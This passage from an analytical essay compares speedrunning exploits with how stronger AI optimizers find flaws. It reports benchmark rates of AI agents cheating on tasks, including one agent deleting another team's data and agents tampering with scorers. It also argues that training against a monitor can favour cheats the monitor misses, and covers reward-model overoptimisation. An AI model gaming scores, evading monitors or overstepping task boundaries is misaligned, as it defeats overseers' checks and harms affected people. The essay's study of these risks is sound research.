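The best recent comparison of this kind is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines some of the results from both sources.

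| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated least of the models in this table, so cheating doesn't simply rise with capability. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models were below 20%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but the margins can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

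AISI reached a similar conclusion from different tasks. It found that more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often, and thinks that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, have a large effect on how often it cheats. In the chess experiment, by contrast, o3 hacked more often than the older o1-preview, but that experiment compares only two models on a single task. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model cheat more often.

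This doesn't show that stronger training pressure is harmless. The models in the table differ in capability, how much reinforcement learning they received, how many flaws their training tasks had, and what their developers did to discourage cheating. These factors probably change together. A company that trains harder on automated scores is likely to see more cheating and do more to suppress it, so a low final cheating rate could mean that the pressure had little effect or that the company worked hard to counteract it.

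The way companies suppress cheating could also affect what the numbers mean. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its training runs and a monitor catches nine cheats out of ten. If training eliminates every kind of cheat that the monitor catches, the true rate falls to 1%, but the measured rate falls to zero because the monitor misses all the cheats that remain. If those cheats raise the score, further training will favour them. The monitor is then part of the training signal, which is where FAR AI's essay expects a helper to be most vulnerable. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which should stop developers from training on them directly, but a model could still have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that monitors usually catch.

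These rates also don't measure depth. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. This was careless and potentially harmful, but it didn't take much skill to find. A model that did this often would have a higher cheating rate than one that occasionally found a subtle way to take over the scoring program. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

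A controlled test of training pressure would start with one model and one set of flawed tasks, vary only the amount of training, and either leave out any training against cheating or keep it constant. Vaid's experiments come closest to this, but they vary what the agents have seen rather than how much they were trained.

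## Is a community learning over decades comparable to a stronger optimizer?

The fastest runners in 2020 finished *Ocarina of Time* in less than half the time that the fastest runners needed in 2012. They were presumably no cleverer than the earlier runners, but they had eight more years of other people's discoveries to build on, and probably better tools. The argument about AI is largely about systems that reason better than their predecessors, so we need to ask whether a community that keeps learning is a fair substitute for such a system.

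### How glitch knowledge builds up

Runners rarely start from scratch. They can watch the current record, copy its route and ask the record holder how the hard parts work. Some communities also build teaching tools. Cook and colleagues describe *Celeste Tech Training*, a small game that teaches the techniques behind fast runs of the platform game *Celeste Classic*. One is the spike jump, which later players could practise without having to discover it themselves. Spikes kill the character only if the character is moving towards them, so a player can rise through them from below, touch the floor under the spikes, regain the ability to dash, and jump away.

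Many contributors specialize, and some never compete. One developer made a version of *Final Fantasy IX* without its cutscenes, which shortened a practice run by several hours and drew more people to the category. Glitch hunters try tricks that worked in other games, because games often share an engine. Runners also learn tricks from tool-assisted runs. GamesRadar's *After 50 hours and over 3,000 attempts* describes how Ejay B, a *Mario Kart Wii* player, wondered whether a "humanly impossible" trick from a tool-assisted run really was impossible. After more than 3,000 attempts, the player succeeded and beat a two-year-old record.

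The 2026 discovery of arbitrary code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* needed a trick from a related game and several people with different knowledge, none of whom seems likely to have done it alone.

### Several kinds of strength at once

Optimization power can come from more attempts, better tools or better reasoning. In a growing community, the first two usually increase together. Suppose a game goes from 50 runners who each practise five hours a week to 500 who each practise ten, and a new tool lets them restart four times as often. They now make 80 times as many attempts per week, and each attempt starts from a better route. If somebody then finds a deep glitch, we can't tell from the game's history which of these changes was responsible, or whether the old community would have found it given a few more years.

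Individual players' reasoning ability hardly changes over the decades, so speedrunning history is evidence of what more searching does, but little evidence of what a better reasoner would do with the same amount of searching. This could bias the comparison in either direction. If better reasoning lets a system find in ten attempts what a community finds in ten million, the history understates what powerful AI could do. If deep exploits mostly require patient testing, a system that reasons far better but gets few attempts might do no better than a community of hobbyists.

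A community is a closer match for a large team of AI agents that share their findings, such as the agents that set up a bulletin board during the ExploitGym test. Like runners, those agents could divide the work and copy each other's successes. They could also do it much faster, because an agent can read a teammate's notes in seconds, while a runner may need weeks to learn a trick.

### The waits between records

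The timing of records gives some information about how communities search. In the appendices to their study, Erdil and Sevilla consider the simplest possible search, in which nobody learns anything. Attempts arrive at a constant rate, and each is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A record that 10% of attempts would beat lasts for ten attempts on average. The next record is typically one that about 5% of attempts would beat, so it lasts for about twenty.

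The exact result is slightly worse than doubling. Each new record's rank is the old rank multiplied by a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected wait is one divided by the rank, so it grows by a factor of 1/U each time. The average of log(1/U) is exactly 1, which makes the typical growth factor e, or about 2.72. If N(i) is the number of attempts up to record number i, then as i grows:

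N(i)^(1/i) → e

This holds for any continuous distribution of finishing times, because only the order of the attempts matters.

Blind sampling would make long series of records practically impossible. The fiftieth record would come at around attempt e^49, or about 2 × 10^21. In general, n blind attempts produce about log(n) + 0.58 records. Speedrun.com hosts some 5.4 million runs across all games. If all of them had been blind attempts at the same category, we would expect about 16 records, whereas the categories that Erdil and Sevilla studied have about 70 each. Runners make many attempts that they never submit, but even a thousand times as many attempts would add only seven records.

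In the real data, the waits are roughly constant or grow slowly. Erdil and Sevilla consider the mismatch too plain to need a statistical test. So at least one assumption must be wrong, either that the rate is constant or that the search is blind.

Growing effort is the simplest explanation for the constant waits between records, and it probably accounts for some of the pattern, especially in a game's early years, but it can't account for most of it. The waits are measured in calendar time, so they could stay constant if the number of attempts per month kept rising. But that number would have to rise by a factor of e for every record, and no community can keep that up for fifty records. A category that became a thousand times more popular would gain only about seven records this way. Erdil and Sevilla also tried a formula in which progress depends on the current record and the resources spent,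 and it fitted the speedrunning data poorly.

Another possibility is that runners recombine tricks. Erdil and Sevilla discuss a model from the economics of growth in which N known recipes can be combined in 2^N ways. Ten tricks give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. If a community finds new tricks at a steady pace and samples at a rate proportional to the number of combinations, the average wait between records settles to a constant. Runners do combine tricks, but they can't make exponentially more attempts, so they would have to dismiss most combinations without trying them. Erdil and Sevilla instead object that anyone who can freely choose both the distribution and the sampling rate can fit any series of falling records, so a good fit explains little.

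Runners also keep what works, which blind sampling doesn't account for. Suppose a game has 20 independent sections, and the maker of a tool-assisted run can retry each one separately and save the best version. In the time it takes to play the game 1,000 times, each section gets 1,000 tries and improves six or seven times after the first try, for a total of about 130 improvements to the run. Playing the whole game blindly 1,000 times would give only six or seven. With separate retries, the wait between records still grows in the long run, but by about 5% per record instead of 172%.

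This invented example shows that few assumptions are needed to produce slowly growing waits. Human runners can't save a perfect section, but they can remember a better route and practise the hardest jump, which has a similar effect. Yin and Wang's model also supports this explanation, because refining one component in it produces far more records than starting over. Cumulative refinement seems the most likely explanation for most of the pattern, with growing effort and new tricks adding to it.

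The timing of the records is mixed evidence for the trend claim. It is good evidence that communities learn, and that they set fifty records with far less searching than they would need by luck alone. But neither the timing nor the sizes of the improvements give any evidence that the later discoveries were deeper.

### AI agents on ten games

AI agents offer a more direct comparison, because researchers can test different models on the same game. *SpeedrunBench*, by Fujinuma and colleagues at Patronus AI and the University of Washington, does this with ten games. In the online setting, an agent watches the screen and chooses its next few actions as the game runs. In the offline setting, it edits a complete list of inputs, has the list replayed, and learns whether it reached the goal and, if it did, at which frame. It normally does this for 200 turns and keeps the fastest version.

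In the online setting, Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. Kimi K3 did not earn it. The best agent took about four times as long as the human time of about 40,435 frames, and it lost much of that time to two defeats that sent it back to recover. The agents were playing the game live, while the human time comes from a route that runners have refined for years, so the difference partly reflects inherited knowledge. The comparison provides no evidence about exploits, because the human record is glitchless.

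The offline results show that inherited knowledge can hurt as well as help. Eleven models worked on the SuperTux level mentioned earlier, both with and without the slow 9,498-frame run as a starting point.

| | With the slow run | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reached the goal | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Fastest result (frames) | 8,412 | 1,844 |
| Slowest result among the eight that could start from nothing | not above 9,498 | 2,405 |

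Every model that could finish the level unaided did far better without an example run. When given one, the models trimmed it but kept its route. The three weakest models never finished without the example. A speedrunning community could face the same trade-off, since a shared route helps beginners finish but may discourage everyone from looking for a different one.

Fujinuma and colleagues also conclude that the number of tests an agent can run matters more than which model it uses. On the SuperTux level, the extra tests may have helped mainly by letting agents escape a bad start, since agents that began without the slow run reached fast times with only one test per turn. One of the plotted improvements was not an exploit and came from cutting the player's deaths in the example run from 13 to 2.

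The agents achieved much less when the starting run was already good. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 2003 tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* lasting 18,834 frames, and after 200 turns it had saved three frames. In a separate experiment, merging two near-optimal runs produced a run 26 frames faster than the better of the two, a small gain from recombination. People improved on the 2003 run far more over the following years, though they also made vastly more than 200 attempts. Its listed time is 5:15.65, and the best tool-assisted time today is 4:54.265. Even allowing a few seconds for differences in when the clock starts, that is a gain of more than 15 seconds, or about 900 frames.

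Fujinuma and colleagues also compared two games to measure how much models already know about a game from their training data. Starting from a complete example run, the best model cut the time to the first badge in *Pokémon Blue* by 24.4%. In *Tuxemon*, a similar but obscure open-source game, the best improvement was 5.9%, and four of the eleven models never reached the equivalent goal. They infer that popular games appear in the training data. That is very likely true, but the example runs also differed, which could explain part of the gap. The *Pokémon* run contained two defeats, and the best model gained a lot by avoiding one of them. The *Tuxemon* run followed a scripted route, which may have had fewer obvious mistakes to remove.

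The paper describes no glitch that an agent discovered. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, since many of the tasks were short, the agents had limited testing, and AI systems already find many flaws in maintained software. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the gap between agents and human runners may have shrunk.

One newer result suggests how quickly game-playing agents are improving. On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack*, a notoriously hard dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny, who reports the win in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), believes it is the first recorded by an agent based on a language model. In January, Kenny had built the software connecting models to the game by hand, and the models struggled. This time Astra built that software itself and could consult the game's source code. The win took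 37,140 turns and was not an attempt at speed, but it shows why it is hard to compare a model separately from its tools, since a strong enough model makes better tools.

### Trackmania: hours against years

The racing series *Trackmania* allows a comparison with a long human search. Its tracks are fixed, and its replay files contain only inputs and always play back identically, according to a TASVideos forum post, *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*. Thousands of players have spent years trying to find faster times on the same tracks, but they can still miss shortcuts. Gamepressure's *Gamers Needed 13 Years to Find This Obvious Shortcut in Trackmania* (2021) reports on one in *Trackmania Nations Forever* that looked simple once somebody thought of it. PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip* describes another that players had discussed for over a decade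 before anyone achieved it.

The Linesight project trains an agent to drive these tracks by reinforcement learning. A personal blog post, *AI - The Death of Human Discovery In Speedrunning?*, recounts a Linesight video in which the agent finds, within hours, shortcuts that took players up to 20 years. That figure can't be right for *Trackmania Nations Forever*, which came out in 2008, though it might refer to the whole series. The post also says that on one track, A02, the agent found a new route and beat a record that had stood for six years. The project's documentation, *Linesight*, makes the more limited claim that the agent beat ten of twelve prestigious world records in the official campaign. It classes all these runs as tool-assisted and says they may not be submitted to the official leaderboards.

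Training hours can understate how much an agent has driven, because the game can run faster than real time. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of such projects up to early 2024, describes an earlier Linesight agent that trained for 80 hours on a famous track at nine times normal speed. That is 720 hours of driving, or 30 days without a break. The agent reached 54.06 seconds, a time that human players took six years to achieve and that would have tied for about 20th place. Its driving time was still tiny compared with what thousands of competitors put in over those years, so the agent learned far more from each hour of driving than the community did.

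The agent did so without anything like a runner's understanding of the game. It sees a small grey image of the screen and earns reward for progress along a reference path. According to Linesight's *Getting started*, it finds improvements by taking a random action 3% of the time during training. On the default track, it needs about 500,000 steps to finish for the first time. So a fairly simple learner with fast, repeatable practice can beat a large community of much better reasoners, at least at finding good routes and driving them precisely.

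Other Trackmania agents have depended more on human knowledge. Expert drivers use a technique called the neo-slide to keep their speed through corners, but an agent trained by the YouTuber Yosh didn't pick it up, because doing it badly is worse than not doing it. According to Hall of Dreams, Yosh first rewarded the agent for every neo-slide, useful or not, and removed that reward once the agent had mastered the move. The agent gradually stopped sliding where it didn't help. It might eventually have learned the technique through a long chain of random actions, but it got there faster because a person already knew the trick.

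Yosh's later work on the game's first track mixed different sources of strength. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record* reports that the human record was 23.79 seconds and that the agent reached 23.75 after hundreds of hours of training. Yosh then added a helper that held the car at the best drifting angle, which brought the time to 23.72. Finally, Yosh trained the agent on each section separately and used brute-force search to look for oditties the agent had missed. This revealed a slightly misaligned seam in the road that could pop the car into the air early, and the time fell to 23.64.

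The seam is the only clear glitch here, and the brute-force search found it. It is a movement quirk, at the mild end of the scale. The agent by itself found 0.04 of the 0.15 seconds gained over the human record, but someone who saw only the final time might credit a stronger optimizer with the whole gain. The other discoveries were better routes and cleaner driving, so even the most impressive Trackmania results are weak evidence on whether stronger search finds deeper exploits.

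### AI takes over decompilation

In autumn 2026, AI began to transform decompilation, one of the slowest parts of glitch hunting. Decompilation reconstructs a program's source code from the version that shipped, and runners search the result for weak points. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from October 2026, reports major milestones in decompiling *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo*. One developer used 17 AI agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 *Call of Duty* game.

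Four days later, the website decomp.dev, where volunteers shared tools and tracked each other's progress, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator, known as Encounter, who called the work historically "brutally difficult". A moderately large game used to take a group of contributors years. Encounter wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra speed up the work significantly, given guidance and code review.

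The jump in output came from a combination of better models, earlier volunteer work, better tools and an unusually clear test, so it doesn't cleanly show a stronger optimizer quickly doing what took a community years. TechSpot points out that many of the finished projects built on five or six years of volunteer work, and that AI often completed the last stretch. The tools had also matured. In the most common form of the task, the new source code must compile into a program that matches the original byte for byte, so an agent can check its own work repeatedly without a person grading it.

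Rebuilding source code is also different from finding an exploit in it. A glitch hunter has no similar check for whether a strange behaviour will turn out to be useful. Still, source code makes the search much easier, so we might see a burst of new glitches in games that agents have just decompiled. Researchers could compare those games with similar ones that nobody has decompiled. If glitch hunters found deeper glitches in the decompiled games, that would be decent evidence that better tools lead to deeper exploits, provided the researchers accounted for people decompiling popular games first.

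The closure also suggests that giving members better tools doesn't necessarily make a community stronger. Encounter complained that people were taking unfinished volunteer projects, completing them with AI and contributing little back. Collaboration had helped make the old search effective, and Encounter described it as "broken". Each person with an AI subscription can now do more but may share less of what they learn.

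### A test that changes only the optimizer

The closest existing test uses a task from AI research. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models tried to improve the method for training a small language model, a contest named after video-game speedruns. Across 153 runs, Claude Fable 5 got the best result, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

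These scores depend on both the strength of the model and how long it ran. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's lasted 2.9. At 24 hours, Fable 5 was listed at about 41% and Opus 5 at about 36%, so most of the final difference between them appeared later. Running time can't explain the much larger difference from GPT-5.5, which was at 8% after 24 hours. The agent program also affects the score, since Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap with one program and 45.8% with another. Better models clearly got better scores on a fixed task, but nobody graded their methods for depth, and improving a training method isn't normally an exploit.

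A proper test of the trend claim would use games, because people already know how to recognize a deep glitch in one. Cook and colleagues suggest a glitch-finding competition, either on games with a set number of known glitches or with a bounty for new ones. They also warn that known glitches can't fully test whether an agent would find a new kind. It is also easy to design a test that gives the answer away. In one of their experiments, a program pressing buttons at random rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs, but it started each time in a level designed to teach that jump, so people had already done the hardest part by deciding where to look.

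The researchers would therefore choose a varied set of games before knowing how breakable they were. They could use newly written games or altered copies, so that no model had read about the glitches in training. Every agent would get the same game version, controls, documents and number of tests. Judges who didn't know which model had produced a glitch would grade it by how much control it gives the player, not how much time it saves. Failed runs would count too. If a weaker model found a deep glitch in 10% of runs and a stronger one in 40%, about 32 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference in a single game.

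Three comparisons would separate the things that speedrunning history mixes together.

| What the researchers change | What they keep the same | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests, tools and starting knowledge | Whether better reasoning finds deeper glitches |
| The number of tests | The model, tools and starting knowledge | Whether more attempts find deeper glitches |
| Whether agents share notes | The model and the total number of tests | Whether collective learning finds deeper glitches |

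The agents would also need a reason to look for deep glitches. If they were rewarded only for speed, they might ignore one that took too long to set up, as the one in *Super Mario Bros.* does. Running the test once with a reward for speed and once with a reward for control would be worthwhile. The *NetHack* result suggests also trying a version where agents can build their own tools. Giving every model identical tools makes the comparison cleaner, but it could hide much of a stronger model's advantage.

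The most useful result would be how many extra attempts it takes to make up for weaker reasoning. If the weaker model caught up when given, say, a hundred times as many tests, a community searching for decades would be a reasonable stand-in for a stronger optimizer, and we could estimate how much stronger. If the weaker model never caught up, no matter how many tests it ran, speedrunning history would understate what better reasoning can find. That seems more likely for exploits with many steps that look useless until the last one, because extra attempts help little there.

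## What changes when the system is repaired?

Speedrunners can choose which release of a game they play, so they rarely lose a glitch when the developer fixes it. The 1996 releases of *Super Mario 64* limit how fast Mario can move forwards but not how fast he can move backwards. A player can make him long-jump backwards up a staircase repeatedly until he is fast enough to get past barriers meant to stop anyone with fewer than 70 stars. Nintendo removed the trick from a 1997 Japanese re-release. Runners who finish with 16 stars or fewer need the trick, so they play an earlier version.

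A speedrunning community never has to give up a discovery. But somebody maintains most of the software that people rely on, and AI developers can change the tests and rewards they use in training. If owners removed exploits as fast as anyone found them, even a very strong search would yield few usable exploits, and we would overestimate what a stronger optimizer could do if we judged by speedrunning.

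### A bug on a live server

A contest of this kind took place in August 2026 over *NetHack*, the dungeon game that GPT-6 Astra won a month later. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, the bug hunter Joseph Thacker recounts asking an AI model, GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue, to break the new version 5.0 on the main public server. Within a few hours, the model found a bug that let a player crash the game at any moment. Crashing it partway through a save let the player duplicate items, including wands that grant wishes. The trick resembles the interrupted save in *Pokémon Red*.

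The server announces players' wishes in a public chat channel. Other players saw a large number of them and alerted the developers, who fixed the bug and then blocked a workaround. They acted in time to stop Thacker from duplicating the items that would have been worth the most points. But he kept his other gains and used them to write hundreds of scrolls that summon krakens, which give a lot of experience when killed. He finished with 29,926,212 points, the highest score on the server for that version. The server's operators let such runs stay on the leaderboard.

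The repair stopped players on that server from using the trick, but it did not undo what Thacker had already gained. The case also shows how much easier it has become to follow up a suspicion. A friend of Thacker's, an expert player, had wondered about that part of the program a year earlier, and the bug was still there when the model examined the code.

### Are well-searched systems nearly free of flaws?

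Skilled people with specialized tools already search the most valuable software. Some people who doubt stories about AI hacking conclude that important systems have few serious flaws left, and that a new searcher would find only minor ones. This assumes that a new searcher looks in much the same way as the old ones. It also assumes that owners hear about the flaws others find, but attackers often keep a good one secret or sell it.

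The strong form of this argument looks wrong after 2026. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, adds that maintainers had revised the faulty code four times and that it had been through security audits and automated testing. An unreleased Anthropic model found the flaw in early September from the source code alone. Google's AI review system had already flagged it in May, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026).

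This exploit is very deep if depth is measured by how much control the attacker gains. An attacker who can reach a machine while it starts up over a network may be able to run code before the operating system loads. ThreatRoundup notes that the attacker must know exactly which firmware the machine has to do this. Without that knowledge, the attacker can only stop the machine from starting.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. The network programmer Glenn Fiedler ran Claude Fable 5 on his own ten-year-old networking libraries, which many games use and which he had thought "completely secure". Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports that the model found serious flaws and that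 Fiedler worked through the night to start fixing them.

These examples are all successes, so they have the same selection problem as glitch videos. The data-transfer tool curl is a counterexample. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic's search. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says Stenberg had assessed 34 of them by early November. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and left nine undecided. At least for curl, the claim that only minor flaws remain could be about right.

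An older study, *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), helps explain how both results are possible. It ran two leading fuzzers, tools that test a program by feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs, on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same flaws twice as fast took about twice as many machines, but finding steadily more new flaws in the same time took exponentially more. For example, if each doubling of the machines turns up five more flaws, finding 50 more takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many machines.

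So anyone who keeps fuzzing a heavily fuzzed program in the same way will find few new flaws. A searcher who reads the code and works out what it does may still find more, as the firmware case suggests. But the study also implies that if doubling the number of machines is enough to find known kinds of flaw twice as fast, an attacker can catch up with a defender's existing discoveries fairly easily.

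### What the 2026 totals show

*100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of security flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, and lists 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) adds that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

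The totals probably overstate the increase in discoveries. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, records grew partly because more organizations can now issue the numbers. But reports from individual projects make it unlikely that this explains most of the doubling.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of catalogued flaws, and KIberblick reports that this share has stayed steady. If the number of catalogued flaws doubled, the same share would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 670, so a steady share doesn't show that AI is mostly finding flaws that don't matter. This is only a rough illustration, because Zero Day Clock warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number catalogued. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, but their count also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, gives 141 for the first eight months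 of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds.

AI-found flaws seem less likely to be exploited so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, put the share exploited at about 1% in July. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. These low rates could mean that the flaws are shallow, or that defenders found and reported them first. The share of flaws that attackers use is a poor measure of depth, since attackers will ignore a deep flaw if an easier one gets them what they want.

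### How many flaws remain?

A simple model shows what stronger search does to a system that people keep repairing. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a year, and people find and fix a fraction p of the flaws present. If N is the number at the start of a year, then:

next year's N = (1 − p) × N + 20

If a system gains 20 flaws a year and people find and fix a fraction p of its flaws each year, the number of flaws, N, settles at 20/p, where fixes balance additions. If they fix 5% a year, 400 flaws remain, and if they fix 50%, 40 remain. Stronger search therefore removes nine tenths of the flaws in this example, whereas in a game that nobody patches it only adds to what players can exploit.

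Once the number of remaining flaws has settled, people fix 20 a year in both cases, because 5% of 400 and 50% of 40 are both 20. We therefore can't tell how many flaws remain from the yearly count of fixes. The count does jump for a while when the search improves, and the table shows what happens if the rate suddenly rises from 5% to 50%.

| Year after the improvement | Flaws at the start of the year | Found and fixed that year |
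|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 220 | 110 |
| 3 | 130 | 65 |
| 4 | 85 | about 43 |
| 5 | about 63 | about 31 |
| Long run | 40 | 20 |

The 2026 surge may be like the first row of this table, with AI working through a backlog of flaws built up over decades. If so, the number of new entries should fall within a few years. If it stays high, either newer models are finding kinds of flaws that earlier ones missed, or people and AI systems are writing flawed code faster. Only the first explanation would support the trend claim.

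Repairs can also create flaws. If each fix introduces b new flaws on average, the number of flaws settles at 20 / (p × (1 − b)). With p at 50%, one new flaw for every ten fixes raises the long-run number from 40 to about 44, and one for every two fixes raises it to 80. If each fix introduces one or more flaws on average, the number never settles.

### Fixing is slower than finding

In the model, people fix flaws as soon as they find them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organizations access to a strong AI model for finding flaws, and its results suggest that people often don't fix them right away. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic's public ledger covered 7,349 of them, and Poireault reports that 5,276 of these were valid and distinct. Anthropic had reported 4,866 to the maintainers without a recorded fix, and only 217 were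 marked as fixed. According to VulnCheck, the project added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes between early September and early November.

The true number of fixes is higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without those fixes appearing in the ledger. A newer count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) lists 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. That rate, about 12%, is better but still leaves a large backlog.

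People are the bottleneck at several stages. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It now lets maintainers request a scan and review the results themselves, which moves some of the checking to people who are often already busy. As with curl, they may spend much of their review time rejecting false alarms.

Suppose the search improves from 5% to 50% as before, but maintainers can fix only 30 flaws a year. In the first year people find 200 flaws and fix 30, leaving 170 known but unfixed. After five years, the total has fallen from about 400 before the search improved to 350, and somebody knows about nearly 300 of those. The system could easily be less safe than before, because known flaws can leak.

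A fix may also take a long time to reach the machines that need it. Anthropic warned that this could take months for the firmware flaw, because server makers have to build new versions and owners have to install them. Details had already leaked by then, and ThreatRoundup mentions public exploit code, although nobody had reported an attack. A server with old firmware still has the flaw, just as an original *Super Mario 64* cartridge still has its glitches, but the attacker benefits when somebody else fails to update.

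### Who gets there first?

Stronger search helps whoever acts first, and defenders have more to do. Once attackers find a flaw, they can use it, but defenders must also write a fix and get it installed before an attacker finds the same flaw.

Suppose an attacker and a defender are equally good at searching, and each finds a given flaw at an average rate of r times per year. After the defender finds it, the fix takes L years to reach users. The attacker gets there first half the time, and otherwise has a second chance during the delay:

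chance that the attacker finds it in time = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − e^(−rL))

With a delay of three months, the results are:

| Search rate on both sides | Chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the fix is in place |
|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 51% |
| Once a year | 61% |
| Ten times a year | 96% |

Both sides improve by the same amount, but the attacker gains an advantage because the delay for repair and installation doesn't shrink. If defenders also cut that delay to a tenth each time the search becomes ten times as fast, the chance stays at 51%. So the outcome depends heavily on whether AI speeds up repair and installation as much as discovery.

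The model leaves out that a published fix helps attackers by showing where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program and attack anyone who hasn't updated. A Google analyst quoted by Greig thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI for this than to look for unknown flaws. Attacks can follow quickly. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of a medical records program that VulnCheck put online in November. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving catalogue numbers.

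It also leaves out a major advantage for defenders, who can search for flaws and remove them before release, when attackers can't yet exploit them. Developers can also remove features that few people need, so that attackers have less to work with. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which Claude looked for ways to do this in 25 open-source projects and flagged 493 issues. Because nobody can exploit removed code, this approach may cope better with a stronger search than fixing flaws one at a time.

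### Retraining a reward model

AI developers can repair a proxy too. A common one is a reward model, trained on comparisons in which a person chooses the better of two answers. If R(A) and R(B) are its scores for two answers, the usual method assumes that people prefer A with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The developer first trains a reward model to score answers in line with the choices people made when comparing them. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly, with a small penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. As the language model changes, it starts to write answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model may badly overrate some of them.

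Developers repair the system by collecting new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, training a new reward model, and repeating the process. If the language model has learned to exploit the old scores, the new comparisons should contain examples of the exploit, so the next reward model can learn to give it lower scores. This resembles patching a game after watching a speedrun.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. It supplied the comparisons and the "gold" score, which the researchers treated as the true quality of an answer. Each round used 6,000 training steps and comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and they repeated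 most experiments eight times.

Retraining helped. With only one round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. With four rounds, each starting again from the original language model, the score stayed positive at that distance for every way of combining the data that the team tried. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. This makes sense, because a reward model trained only on the latest answers could become vulnerable again to an exploit that an earlier round had fixed.

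But the repair was incomplete. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full range of scores instead of just the averages, they found that the mismatch grew again in every round as the language model moved far from its starting point. A stronger optimizer would probably get that far sooner.

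These results are good evidence that repair can narrow proxy divergence, but they don't show whether it can keep up as the optimizer gets stronger, because every round used the same small language model and the same amount of training. The judge was also correct by definition, whereas human judges can be fooled. If they prefer a persuasive wrong answer, the next reward model will learn the same mistake from the new comparisons.

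### Undoing what the model learned

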